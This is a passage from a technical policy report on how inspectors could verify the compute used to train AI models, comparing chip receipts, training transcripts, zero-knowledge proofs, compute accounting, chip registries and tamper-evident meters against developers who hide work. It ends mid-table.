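Keeping the higher count also works if the developer trains branch A on the same chips as the base without restarting them. Those chips' counters then rise from 6 to 7, so the receipt for branch A shows 7. The receipt for branch B shows 6 for the base's chips and 2 for branch B's own. Keeping the higher count for the base's chips gives 7 + 2 = 9 again.

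This works only if the developer keeps the detailed logs. If it had kept only the totals of 7 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 operations, an inspector could not tell how much work the branches shared and could certify only that the merged model took no more than 15 × 10^24 operations. The developer can withhold the details from the public, but the guarantee processors must still have access to them.

### Data without a receipt

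Training text usually comes from outside the cluster and has no receipt, so a developer could hide the results of earlier training in it. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a dataset of 15.6 trillion tokens takes up about 62 terabytes at four bytes per token. The whole model could therefore fit in 1.3 per cent of the dataset.

Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. In one, the guarantee processor records a hash of the incoming data, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor later confirms that they inspected data with a matching hash and that people produced the data, perhaps after checking the sources of a random sample.

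The other defence is a delay, where the system accepts data only if someone registered its hash long enough ago, perhaps three months. If each run had a limit of 10^26 operations, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27, with nine waits totalling 27 months (Petrie and Aarne round this up to 30). A delay may help slow a forbidden project, but it doesn't correct the total, so certification would depend on the audit.

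Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely as long as the log tracked the total. Petrie and colleagues call hidden compute in training data an open problem but think researchers can probably solve it.

### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, starts from the model instead of the operation count. During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's parameters, also called weights. Because these depend on all the training so far, they can serve as a fingerprint of the run:

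1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip, saves a copy of the weights in its memory and records their hash where the developer can't change it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the random seed, the training data in order and regular checkpoints.
3. An inspector chooses chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the transcript that explains each snapshot.
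4. On a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, the inspector re-runs a few stretches of training between checkpoints and compares the results with the transcript.

The results only have to be close, because tiny hardware differences make two identical runs drift apart.

A genuine transcript shows the model's parameter count (P) and the number of tokens it processed (D). With evidence for both figures, the inspector can calculate model operations as 6 × P × D and compare the result with the executed operations recorded by the meters.

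The developer would have to pay for the pauses, the re-running and the storage of checkpoints, which may each take up terabytes. Re-running 1 per cent of a run of 10^25 operations would take 1,000 chips about three days at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each. The developer's secrets would stay on the trusted cluster, and outside it the inspector would receive only hashes.

Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would need to check. If a company owned 100,000 H100s and each saved a snapshot every ten days on average, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end. This calculation covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit, because few chips would save a snapshot just after the model crossed the limit. Random snapshots could therefore expose a large violation, but inspectors would need a complete and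 genuine transcript to certify a total near the limit.

Shavit leaves forged transcripts as an unsolved problem. His scheme builds on an earlier method called proof of learning, which researchers have already spoofed. A developer might falsely claim that a snapshot showed the random starting weights, or report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would require developers to generate all starting weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that inspectors could reproduce them. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude legitimate runs that start from an existing model. To check those runs, inspectors would also need the earlier model's transcript.

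Scher and Thiergart estimate that weight logging on chips is one to five years away. They also suggest testing whether a checkpoint has memorised the data that the transcript lists just before it. However, Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that passing this test doesn't rule out training on other, undeclared data. An inspector checking compliance with a compute threshold is looking for such undeclared training.

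### Recording every update

Later researchers have tried to make re-running training more reliable or reduce the compute it requires. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which an auditor repeats the training. The developer trains at higher numerical precision and stores its rounding decisions so the auditor can reproduce the result on different hardware. The developer must trust the auditor with the weights, and the method does not yet work for training spread across many machines.

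Liu and Sharma's system re-runs much less, repeating only about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random. Software first records every update in a signed chain, with fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the update. The tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and at most two GPUs. In the main multi-GPU tests, the system increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent.

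If a developer falsifies n updates and the software checks each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.99^n. That is 37 per cent for 100 false updates and under 1 per cent for 500. The system is therefore good at catching data tampering, which usually affects many updates, but hidden compute might affect only one. A developer could apparently train elsewhere for weeks and enter the result as a single update, which the software would miss 99 times out of 100.

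The practical version also depends on a signing program that runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour. The chain covers updates and data, not chip operations, so an inspector would have to calculate the operations from the updates and separately add work such as text generation.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a much lighter record. The developer signs claims about a run, including its code, type of accelerator, start and end times and a checksum of its logs, and binds them to the hash of the released model. Anyone can detect later changes to the claims, but the signature does not show that the original claims were true.

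### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an inspector that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model and data without disclosing them. It then generates a proof that the committed inputs lead to the claimed result. The inspector can check this proof much faster than it could repeat the calculation.

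Generating the proof takes a lot of the developer's computing time. According to a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a finished model because it takes much longer, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of a million steps would take over 28 years to prove.

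Kaizen does solve the problem of proof length. According to another survey, *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), each new proof covers the latest round of training and confirms that the previous proof was valid. The length of the final proof therefore doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

Liang and colleagues prove how well a committed model performs on data that an auditor chooses after the commitment, rather than proving the training itself. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This can verify a claim about a model's abilities, but it does not show how much compute the developer used to train it.

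VeriLoRA, the largest demonstration of a system that proves training steps, covers much less than a full run. It proved single fine-tuning steps on models of up to 13 billion parameters, at about 250 seconds a step (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, and it replaced the GPU's floating-point arithmetic with an approximation that was easier to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) likewise limits its proof to a form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters. The proof reveals only hashes, budgets and whether the run followed the agreed policy.

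Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving all of training in this way would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training itself. Their June 2026 design would prove only random samples:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, its starting weights, its dataset and a maximum number of operations.
2. During training, the chips publish hashes of intermediate results, and a device that the auditor trusts records hashes of the traffic between machines.
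3. The auditor picks a training step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the step and proves that those numbers follow from the committed design.
4. Each proof adds the step's operations to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the committed maximum.

If at least 1 per cent of the numbers in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random would almost certainly detect the error, since the chance of missing it is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^-20.

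The auditor would learn the model's number of layers and approximate size, but the rest of its architecture would stay private. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the increase would come from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time.

These figures are calculated, not measured. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training in several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, but list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs use.

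The running total comes from the committed design, not from a chip meter, so it counts declared model operations. An inspector would also need to know that the committed starting weights were random. Otherwise, the developer could start with a model it had already trained.

### The methods compared

| | What it shows | Added cost | What the inspector learns | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
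| Receipts | upper limit on the operations behind a result | guarantee processors on every chip, and logs of up to about 30 MB | as little as "below the limit" | no prototype reported |
| Snapshots and transcripts | the declared run probably produced the sampled weights | storage, pauses and partial re-running | hashes, with the details kept on a trusted cluster | none for the whole scheme |
| Liu and Sharma's signed updates | recorded updates probably followed the declared method | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | fingerprints of the data and updates, plus the starting model | 2 billion parameters on two GPUs |
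| Zero-knowledge proofs | the developer carried out the committed calculation | 250 seconds per fine-tuning step; an estimated 2 to 10% for sampled pre-training | the claim and the model's approximate size | single fine-tuning steps at 13 billion parameters |

Receipts suit a cumulative threshold best because they can combine work from many chips and earlier models without counting it twice, but they also need the most new hardware. A regulator with legal powers over a company could start with transcripts, which developers can save on existing machines, though it would still have to accept the risk of a well-made forgery. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful between rival governments that cannot agree on an inspector to trust with their secrets.

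### Reinforcement learning on separate chips

In reinforcement learning, one group of chips may generate answers while another trains the model on those answers. The training chips then send updated parameters to the generating chips, and the cycle repeats.

A single running total would quickly overcount the work. If two groups take turns doing one unit of work, and each adds the total it receives to its own, the totals go 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and so on, reaching 143 after ten units. A log with a separate entry for each group would correctly show five units for each.

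Computation spent on discarded answers is harder to count. Petrie and Aarne warn that their log may miss the computation behind results that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning examples. Because a counter covers the whole session, a failed attempt still counts if the same chip later sends a good answer. But if ten chips each generate ten answers and only one chip sends any, the log misses the 90 answers generated by the other nine. Under the European rules, all 100 may count, so a developer could lower its metered total by filtering answers before they leave the generating chips. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every generating chip to send its final log, even if it sends no answers.

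Shavit suggests that developers commit to their training data in advance, which makes transcripts harder to forge, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the data during training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that developers commit to the random seeds instead, so that the same model would reproduce the same answers. They recommend starting with tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a fixed rule can grade the answers without a second model.

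### Synthetic data from another company

Suppose a developer buys 10^12 tokens of private text that another company generated with a model of 10^11 parameters. Generating the text took at least 2 × 10^23 operations. The seller used 5 × 10^25 operations to train its model, and the buyer uses 4 × 10^24 to train its own.

If the seller's chips issued receipts, these would trace back to the random starting weights of the seller's model. The buyer's log would then include the training of that model and total 5.42 × 10^25 operations, over five times the European threshold. The Commission's approach leaves out the training of the model that generated the text, which would bring the total to about 4.2 × 10^24. Leaving out that training would require the seller's certificate to show where training ended and text generation began.

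Without receipts, the text would count as outside data. An audit could not confirm that people wrote it, so the inspector would have to estimate the operations used to generate it from the amount of text and the size of the seller's model. That estimate would leave out any text the seller generated and threw away. Transcripts and zero-knowledge proofs of the buyer's training could show which text the buyer used, but not how much compute the seller needed to produce it.

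### Training without a clear end

Some developers may keep updating a model instead of finishing it and starting a new one. If a model begins at 8 × 10^24 operations and each monthly update adds 3 × 10^23, it passes the European threshold in the seventh month. Receipts still work in this case because each version's certificate includes the log of the version before. If 100,000 chips started new sessions every month, the log would grow by about 3 megabytes a month.

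Transcripts would be more of a burden because the developer would have to keep old data and checkpoints for as long as inspectors might question a later version. The zero-knowledge design would need a new commitment for each update, since the developer cannot commit to data that does not exist yet. Each new running total would have to start from the previous one.

Models that began training before meters existed would have no receipts for that period, so the first certificate would have to rely on the developer's declared figure. If that figure were 8 × 10^24 operations, with the 30 per cent margin that the European Commission allows, it could be wrong by 2.4 × 10^24, as many operations as eight months of updates would use. Later metering, however accurate, would not reduce that error.

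## Accounting for chips and hours outside the declaration

Receipts and transcripts can link work to a model only if a meter or log recorded the work. A developer could avoid these records by training on chips it never declared. It could also run a secret job on declared chips and report the operations as something else, such as answering customers' requests. Accurate meters on the declared chips would expose neither deception, so an inspector who certifies a total needs evidence that the declaration is complete.

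### Correct and complete declarations

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's work into four tasks:

1. Confirm that the declared work took place as described.
2. Confirm that the declared work follows the rules.
3. Rule out large undeclared uses of declared clusters.
4. Rule out large undeclared clusters.

This division is adapted from the IAEA, which checks whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. The last two tasks concern completeness.

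A developer who wants to hide training will look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that check. The developer could also split a run between declared and hidden chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the limit for the whole system.

### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting to rule out secret jobs on declared chips. The inspector adds up the compute that went to verified uses, subtracts it from the total the chips performed or could have performed, and checks whether the remainder is enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart describe the same argument in chip-hours, with the operator showing that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run.

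Suppose a developer declares 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs them for 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation. They perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

operations. A hidden run of 10^25 would be about 6 per cent of that, so to exclude it the inspector has to explain about 94 per cent.

Without a meter, the inspector doesn't know that utilisation was 40 per cent. If the chips could have reached 60 per cent, they could have performed 2.3 × 10^26 operations, and the inspector would have to explain 96 per cent of them. An honest developer could not account for that many, because its chips performed only 1.6 × 10^26. Even if the inspector verified all of these, 7.8 × 10^25 possible operations would remain unexplained, enough for seven hidden runs. Baker and colleagues would reduce this problem by estimating the best utilisation developers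 can achieve in practice for each type of work. Inspectors could also help an inefficient developer reach that level.

A meter distinguishes work from idle time, which removes most of the difficulty. With the 2.3 per cent margin from the earlier error budget, the true total could be 3.6 × 10^24 operations above the reading. The inspector would then need to explain about 96 per cent of the reading instead of 94 per cent.

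The inspector must also convert declared model operations into executed ones. A false claim of full recomputation could hide a quarter of the reading, or 3.9 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of executed to model operations. The strictest cap would ban recomputation, which would make training substantially less efficient.

Power readings create another loophole, because one reading can fit different amounts of different work. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server's reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fits either 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The developer declares 100 operations of each job but actually ran 200 of each, so half of the work stays secret. A meter that counted operations directly would expose this.

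Large sites are harder to check. Ten times as many chips would perform 1.6 × 10^27 operations in the same 90 days, and a hidden run of 10^25 operations would be 0.6 per cent of that, well within the meters' margin of error. Calculating the balance every month would not help much if the developer spread the run over several months. Statistical tests could reveal a persistent gap, but not one smaller than the error that all the meters share.

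### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors calculate a similar balance. For each period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In the earlier example of an enrichment plant, the missing 2 tonnes of uranium were the material unaccounted for. This figure is rarely exactly zero, even when nothing has been diverted, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, ten times the approximate amount the IAEA considers enough for one weapon. Very large data centres have the same problem, because a small percentage of their output is enough for a violation.

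If the accounts for nuclear material don't balance, inspectors can measure the stock again, but they can't remeasure what chips did in the past. Missing uranium must also still be somewhere, whereas the chips may have been idle during unexplained chip-hours. Compute is easier to account for in one respect, because a developer can't save this month's idle hours for a secret run next year.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who cannot explain enough of the total first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious part more closely. In an extreme case, the inspectors could demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

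### Re-running samples of declared work

Developers usually have an incentive to understate the compute behind a model so that it stays below a legal threshold. Under compute accounting, a developer hiding a secret run has to overstate its permitted work instead, until that work appears to account for all of its chip-hours.

A developer could overstate its declared computation by declaring the same job twice, submitting code with calculations that its chips never performed, or declaring customers' requests whose answers it could predict without running the whole model. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates, checking the code for unnecessary calculations, and requiring the developer's intermediate results to match those of a re-run. They consider adding unnecessary calculations the hardest of these tricks to counter.

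The main check is to re-run a random sample of the declared work on trusted computers. Suppose false claims account for 6.4 per cent of the declared operations, enough to hide a run of 10^25 operations in the 50,000-chip example. If the inspector samples segments with probability proportional to their operations, and a re-run always exposes a false one, checking 70 segments leaves about a 1 per cent chance of missing the deception (0.936^70). If a re-run exposes a false segment only half the time, the inspector needs to check about 140.

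Random sampling works badly against some forgeries. A developer could join records from different training runs and present them as one. Each segment would pass a re-run, and the only discrepancies would be at the joins, so inspectors need a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment. A developer could also write training code that copies finished parameters from the supposed training data instead of calculating them. The re-run would then reproduce the declared result even though no training had taken place. Baker and colleagues propose checking that the code has the structure of real training, but they note that researchers have done only limited experiments on defences against forged records.

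The inspector must also check inference, the use of finished models, because it may account for much of a cluster's work. The developer would store requests and answers, along with the random seeds used to generate the answers. In some mixture-of-experts models, one customer's request can affect how the model handles another's, so the inspector would have to re-run whole batches. Rounding differences are another obstacle, but developers could avoid them by using integer arithmetic. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add around 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of inference. Privacy is a bigger concern, and they suggest keeping the records for only a few days or letting large customers store their own.

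### Workload classification

Inspectors could check more chip-hours if they could recognise training without re-running anything. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used the power draw of one Nvidia H200 to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computation. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on models that were not in its training data. Its macro-averaged F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and weights each category equally, was 0.955 out of 1.

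Training was particularly recognisable from the optimiser update, the point in each step when the software changes the model's parameters. Most of the signal was at frequencies below about 20 kilohertz. Capturing that range takes at least 40,000 readings a second, while Nvidia's built-in sensor provides about ten new values a second.

If a classifier mislabelled 3 per cent of the operations in the 50,000-chip example, the error would be 4.7 × 10^24 operations, about half of a hidden run of 10^25. A developer trying to deceive the classifier could cause a much larger error. Gargiulo also recorded 680 power traces from four methods of disguising training as inference, and describes them as initial insights rather than a comprehensive test. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) gives disguise a larger role, with 59 of its 93 training workloads imitating inference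 or non-AI work. Its dataset also has 40 real inference workloads and 19 non-AI ones. The paper uses readings available through software, which are easier to fake than external power measurements.

Ansari warns that training and inference may converge, making them harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model generates answers during training. Baker and colleagues treat workload classification only as a supplement, because it cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

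Inspectors could instead make training impractical on chips that the developer declares for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, giving a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link could carry text answers, but not the corrections that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not to the developer's code.

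### Records of network traffic

Chips that work on one model constantly exchange data, so inspectors could compare that traffic with the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single recording device would fill a one-terabyte drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds. The devices would therefore have to save random samples or analyse the traffic immediately. Nobody has yet worked out how to use these records to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program.

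Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would record only the traffic that enters or leaves the data centre:

1. A gateway intercepts every message and overwrites the parts of its header that could carry a hidden signal.
2. The gateway calculates a hash of the message's contents and sends only the hash to the inspector. The developer can watch this link to make sure that nothing else gets out.
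3. The developer stores the original messages.
4. The inspector later chooses some hashes, and the developer must supply the matching messages to a secure facility, where software compares them with the declared work.

This would not stop a secret run inside the data centre, but it would make the results harder to get out. A developer that used the secret model to answer customers would also leave a record of answers that the declared model might not reproduce. The design depends on physical monitoring, because someone could otherwise carry the model out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Their design does not cover undeclared chips.

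### Cloud-provider records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. For billing, these companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare these records with the developer's declaration. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips with fast connections for long enough has probably trained a large model.

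These records give only an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. A developer could also divide a run between two cloud companies to keep each part below the threshold. To detect this, a regulator would have to combine both cloud companies' records and know that the customer was the same. Erben and colleagues discuss identity checks like those banks use against money laundering.

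The records are less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same corporate group. The European Union also has limited reach because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud providers for records as proof of compliance.

### Chip registries

A registry would list each AI chip with its owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a registry. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

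Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a registry lists a million chips and 1 per cent are missing from their declared locations, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Even 1 per cent matters, because those 10,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about a month.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips. Further research could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to their owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

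A reporting threshold can also be too high. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster just below that threshold could perform 10^25 operations in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation.

### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites can detect a large data centre by its cooling equipment. The table combines descriptions from Koopmanschap and Barten with the time each site would need to perform 10^25 operations at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip.

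| H100s or equivalent | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | large cooling plant on an unusually small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container | 8 years |

In one test, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt limit comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are also less useful for small sites, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as 100 H100s.

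Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could together reach 10^25 operations in a month if the developer could train efficiently across them. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. The satellite test also did not include sites that their owners were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners deliberately hid their sites, inspectors could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

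### Readiness of the evidence

| Evidence | Readiness | Known accuracy or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | needs trusted computers and better defences against forgery | limited experiments only |
| Workload classification | laboratory tests | 97% on one H200 |
| Traffic records at the site boundary | design | does not detect the secret run itself |
| Cloud-provider records | much of the data exists, but legal access is difficult | upper limit on each customer's compute |
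| Chip registry | physical inspections could begin now | owners known for 78% of existing chips, locations for 15% |
| Satellite searches | usable now | in one test, found all sites above 10 MW and none below |

Methods that are ready to use can show who has enough chips for a large run, but most methods for showing what the chips did need more development. Inspectors therefore could not yet explain 94 per cent of a large cluster's work with confidence. Even a regulator that can demand a company's records would rely partly on the company's own account.

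### What a correct total leaves out

Even if an inspector overcomes these problems and certifies that training a model took 9 × 10^24 operations, neither that total nor a certified split between training and inference would show what data the developer used, what the model can do or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities. If an agreement banned training on certain biological data, inspectors would need evidence about individual jobs, and the total would be of almost no use. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that proving a model's training stayed below a limit would not prove that the limit addressed the danger.

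This objection is much weaker for the European threshold, where the total determines whether a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, than for agreements about what models can do. The round of preference tuning mentioned earlier would be 0.0003 per cent of the work in the 50,000-chip example, far too little to show up in any balance.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network recorders, external sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors would use compute accounting to limit how much work a developer could hide, and would test the declared models and data separately. The accounting would also make those tests harder to cheat, because the developer would have less spare compute for forging a training record. Staff could expose a false declaration that the instruments missed,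 and a large project may have hundreds of them. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, although a secret project might involve far fewer people.

Combining verification methods lowers the chance of missing a violation only if more than one of them can detect it. If re-running and network records each missed a secret job on declared chips 20 per cent of the time, and their failures were independent, both would miss it only 4 per cent of the time. Neither would help inspectors find an undeclared data centre. For that, they would need registries, site searches and informants.

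## Protecting a chip meter against tampering

Even if inspectors find every chip, they still have to rely on its meter's reading. The developer keeps the meter in its own building, controls the computers around it and may avoid legal duties if the total is low. Most chip security is designed to protect an owner's data from outsiders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that a compute meter instead needs protection from the owner. For each design, an inspector has to ask which parts the owner could alter and who vouches for the rest.

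### From a count to a certificate

A trustworthy reading depends on several parts working together:

1. A counter adds up operations in a part of the chip that the owner's software cannot change.
2. The chip holds an identity key, which is a private key that never leaves it. The inspector receives the matching public key before metering starts.
3. When the inspector asks, or at set times, the chip puts its total, the time and a serial number into a short message and signs it with the private key.
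4. The inspector uses the public key to confirm that this chip signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.
5. Inspectors visit to check that the chip, its firmware and its seals are intact.

The signed message is a form of attestation, which protects a reading only after the chip signs it. If someone has interfered with the counter, the chip signs a wrong total and the signature is still valid. If the owner can copy the private key, any computer can produce false readings with valid signatures for that chip.

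Someone could also hide work by restarting the chip, which can reset the meter's counter. Even if the meter permanently saves its total once a minute, a restart could erase up to a minute of work from the count, or 6 × 10^16 operations at a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. In the earlier 29-day example, each chip performs about 10^21 operations, so a hundred restarts could hide at most 0.6 per cent of them. The meter should also keep a permanent count of restarts, so that the inspector can add the maximum loss for each one.

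An owner could also resubmit an old reading. If a chip's total was 3.0 × 10^20 operations on Monday and 4.4 × 10^20 on Friday, sending Monday's message on Friday would hide 1.4 × 10^20 operations. The inspector can prevent this by sending a new random number with each request and requiring the chip to include it in the signed message. Chips with no outside connection have to rely on serial numbers instead, and the inspector collects the latest reading in person.

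The clock that dates the readings should run on a battery so that the owner can't stop it by switching off the power. Petrie and Aarne also want enough memory to store months of logs, with a small protected memory used to detect any change to the rest.

### What current chips can prove

Data-centre chips already have some of these parts. Nvidia fuses identity keys into the H100 during manufacture, according to Ansari, and the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature before starting. It can also send a signed report of its state, which an inspector could use to check the firmware but not to count the operations the chip has performed.

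Monfared and colleagues report that current GPUs, including the H100, have no sealed log of their use. Software with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. The accuracy tests described earlier do not address this problem, because nobody in them tried to falsify the counters.

Nvidia's confidential computing mode isolates a customer's work from the machine's operator, and a regulator might use it to isolate metering software too. However, Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken it at low cost, and Nvidia does not claim that it withstands advanced physical attacks.

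In 2025 the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using such features to create signed records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads at the start. A temporary key then signs the code and data the machine loads later. Petrie and Aarne think such records may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. But when they wrote, Nvidia's feature did not yet work across several servers, and a developer could still run other software without creating a record.

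### Three designs for a meter on the chip

The cheapest of the three designs that Ansari compares uses the counters already in the chip. New firmware would add up their readings and sign the total. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a hostile owner, because engineers made the counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware interfaces. A signature check stops simple changes to the firmware, and a version check can stop the owner from reinstalling an older release with known flaws. But physical interference can sometimes make a chip accept unsigned firmware.

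Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, like those Petrie proposed for usage allowances. An attacker would have to defeat many of them. But no single barrier surrounds them all, and each is very small. Ansari doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

That objection looks manageable on transistor count alone. Ten thousand blocks of the original size take up 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors, so blocks five times as large would take up 2.5 per cent. Showing that the defences work is harder, because a flaw in the common design would affect every block.

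The remaining design puts a single guarantee processor in a tamper-evident enclosure. Engineers can concentrate their defences there, but an attacker who compromises that processor defeats the whole meter. Passing all the chip's data through it might also slow training. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic between GPUs would take arithmetic equal to about 3 per cent of an H100's capacity, and encrypting traffic on the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5 per cent. Dedicated circuits could do this work, but Ansari notes that nobody has published the effect on performance.

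If the guarantee processor reads the chip's existing counters, an owner who can alter those counters can still lower the total. The enclosure therefore also has to protect the accelerator and its connection to the guarantee processor.

### Enclosures

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes several levels of protection. Tamper-resistant hardware costs more to attack than some attackers can afford. Tamper-evident hardware may not stop an attack, but it lets an inspector quickly see that one has happened. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys or disabling the chip.

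Banks and other institutions already use small sealed computers to protect cryptographic keys. As of April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 security standard, according to Petrie and Aarne. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure.

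A mesh of fine wires in the enclosure's walls can detect a breach, because cutting the wires changes the mesh's electrical properties. The chip can derive its identity key from those properties, so opening the enclosure destroys the key. This works without a battery, but deriving the key may take several seconds, so active sensors are better at catching a fast attack.

An enclosure can surround one chip, a server, a rack or a whole building. Larger ones are easier to design, but technicians have to open them more often. On the estimate used earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips has about 1,400 hardware failures in 29 days. If each failure meant opening an enclosure around a 72-chip rack, technicians would open every rack about once a month on average. With an enclosure around each chip, they would open at most 1.4 per cent of the enclosures in that time. Another option is to install spare chips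 inside each rack and leave failed ones in place.

### Meters outside the chip

The external power meter described earlier requires much less trust in the chipmaker, and inspectors can replace it without warning. A developer could still tamper with it or run an extra cable around it, so inspectors would need to seal the meter and trace the wiring, as they do with industrial meters.

Someone who lowered the chip counters would then have to falsify the power meter's readings too. On the A100 measurements described earlier, 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic use between 1.1 × 10^13 and 2.2 × 10^13 joules. If the altered counters showed half the true number of operations, the inspector would expect at most 1.1 × 10^13 joules, and nearly every run would look suspicious. If they showed 70 per cent, the limit would be 1.5 × 10^13 joules, and an energy-efficient run could pass. The power meter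 would therefore expose large undercounts, but it could miss one big enough to move a model below a threshold.

An inspector could also put a guarantee processor in the network card that connects chips to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already fits its own network cards in Nvidia's racks, so Petrie and Aarne see this as a promising way to add the processor without redesigning the accelerator. The processor would monitor data moving between servers, but it would still need a source for the operation count.

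| Design | Cost | Main weak point | Whom the inspector must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
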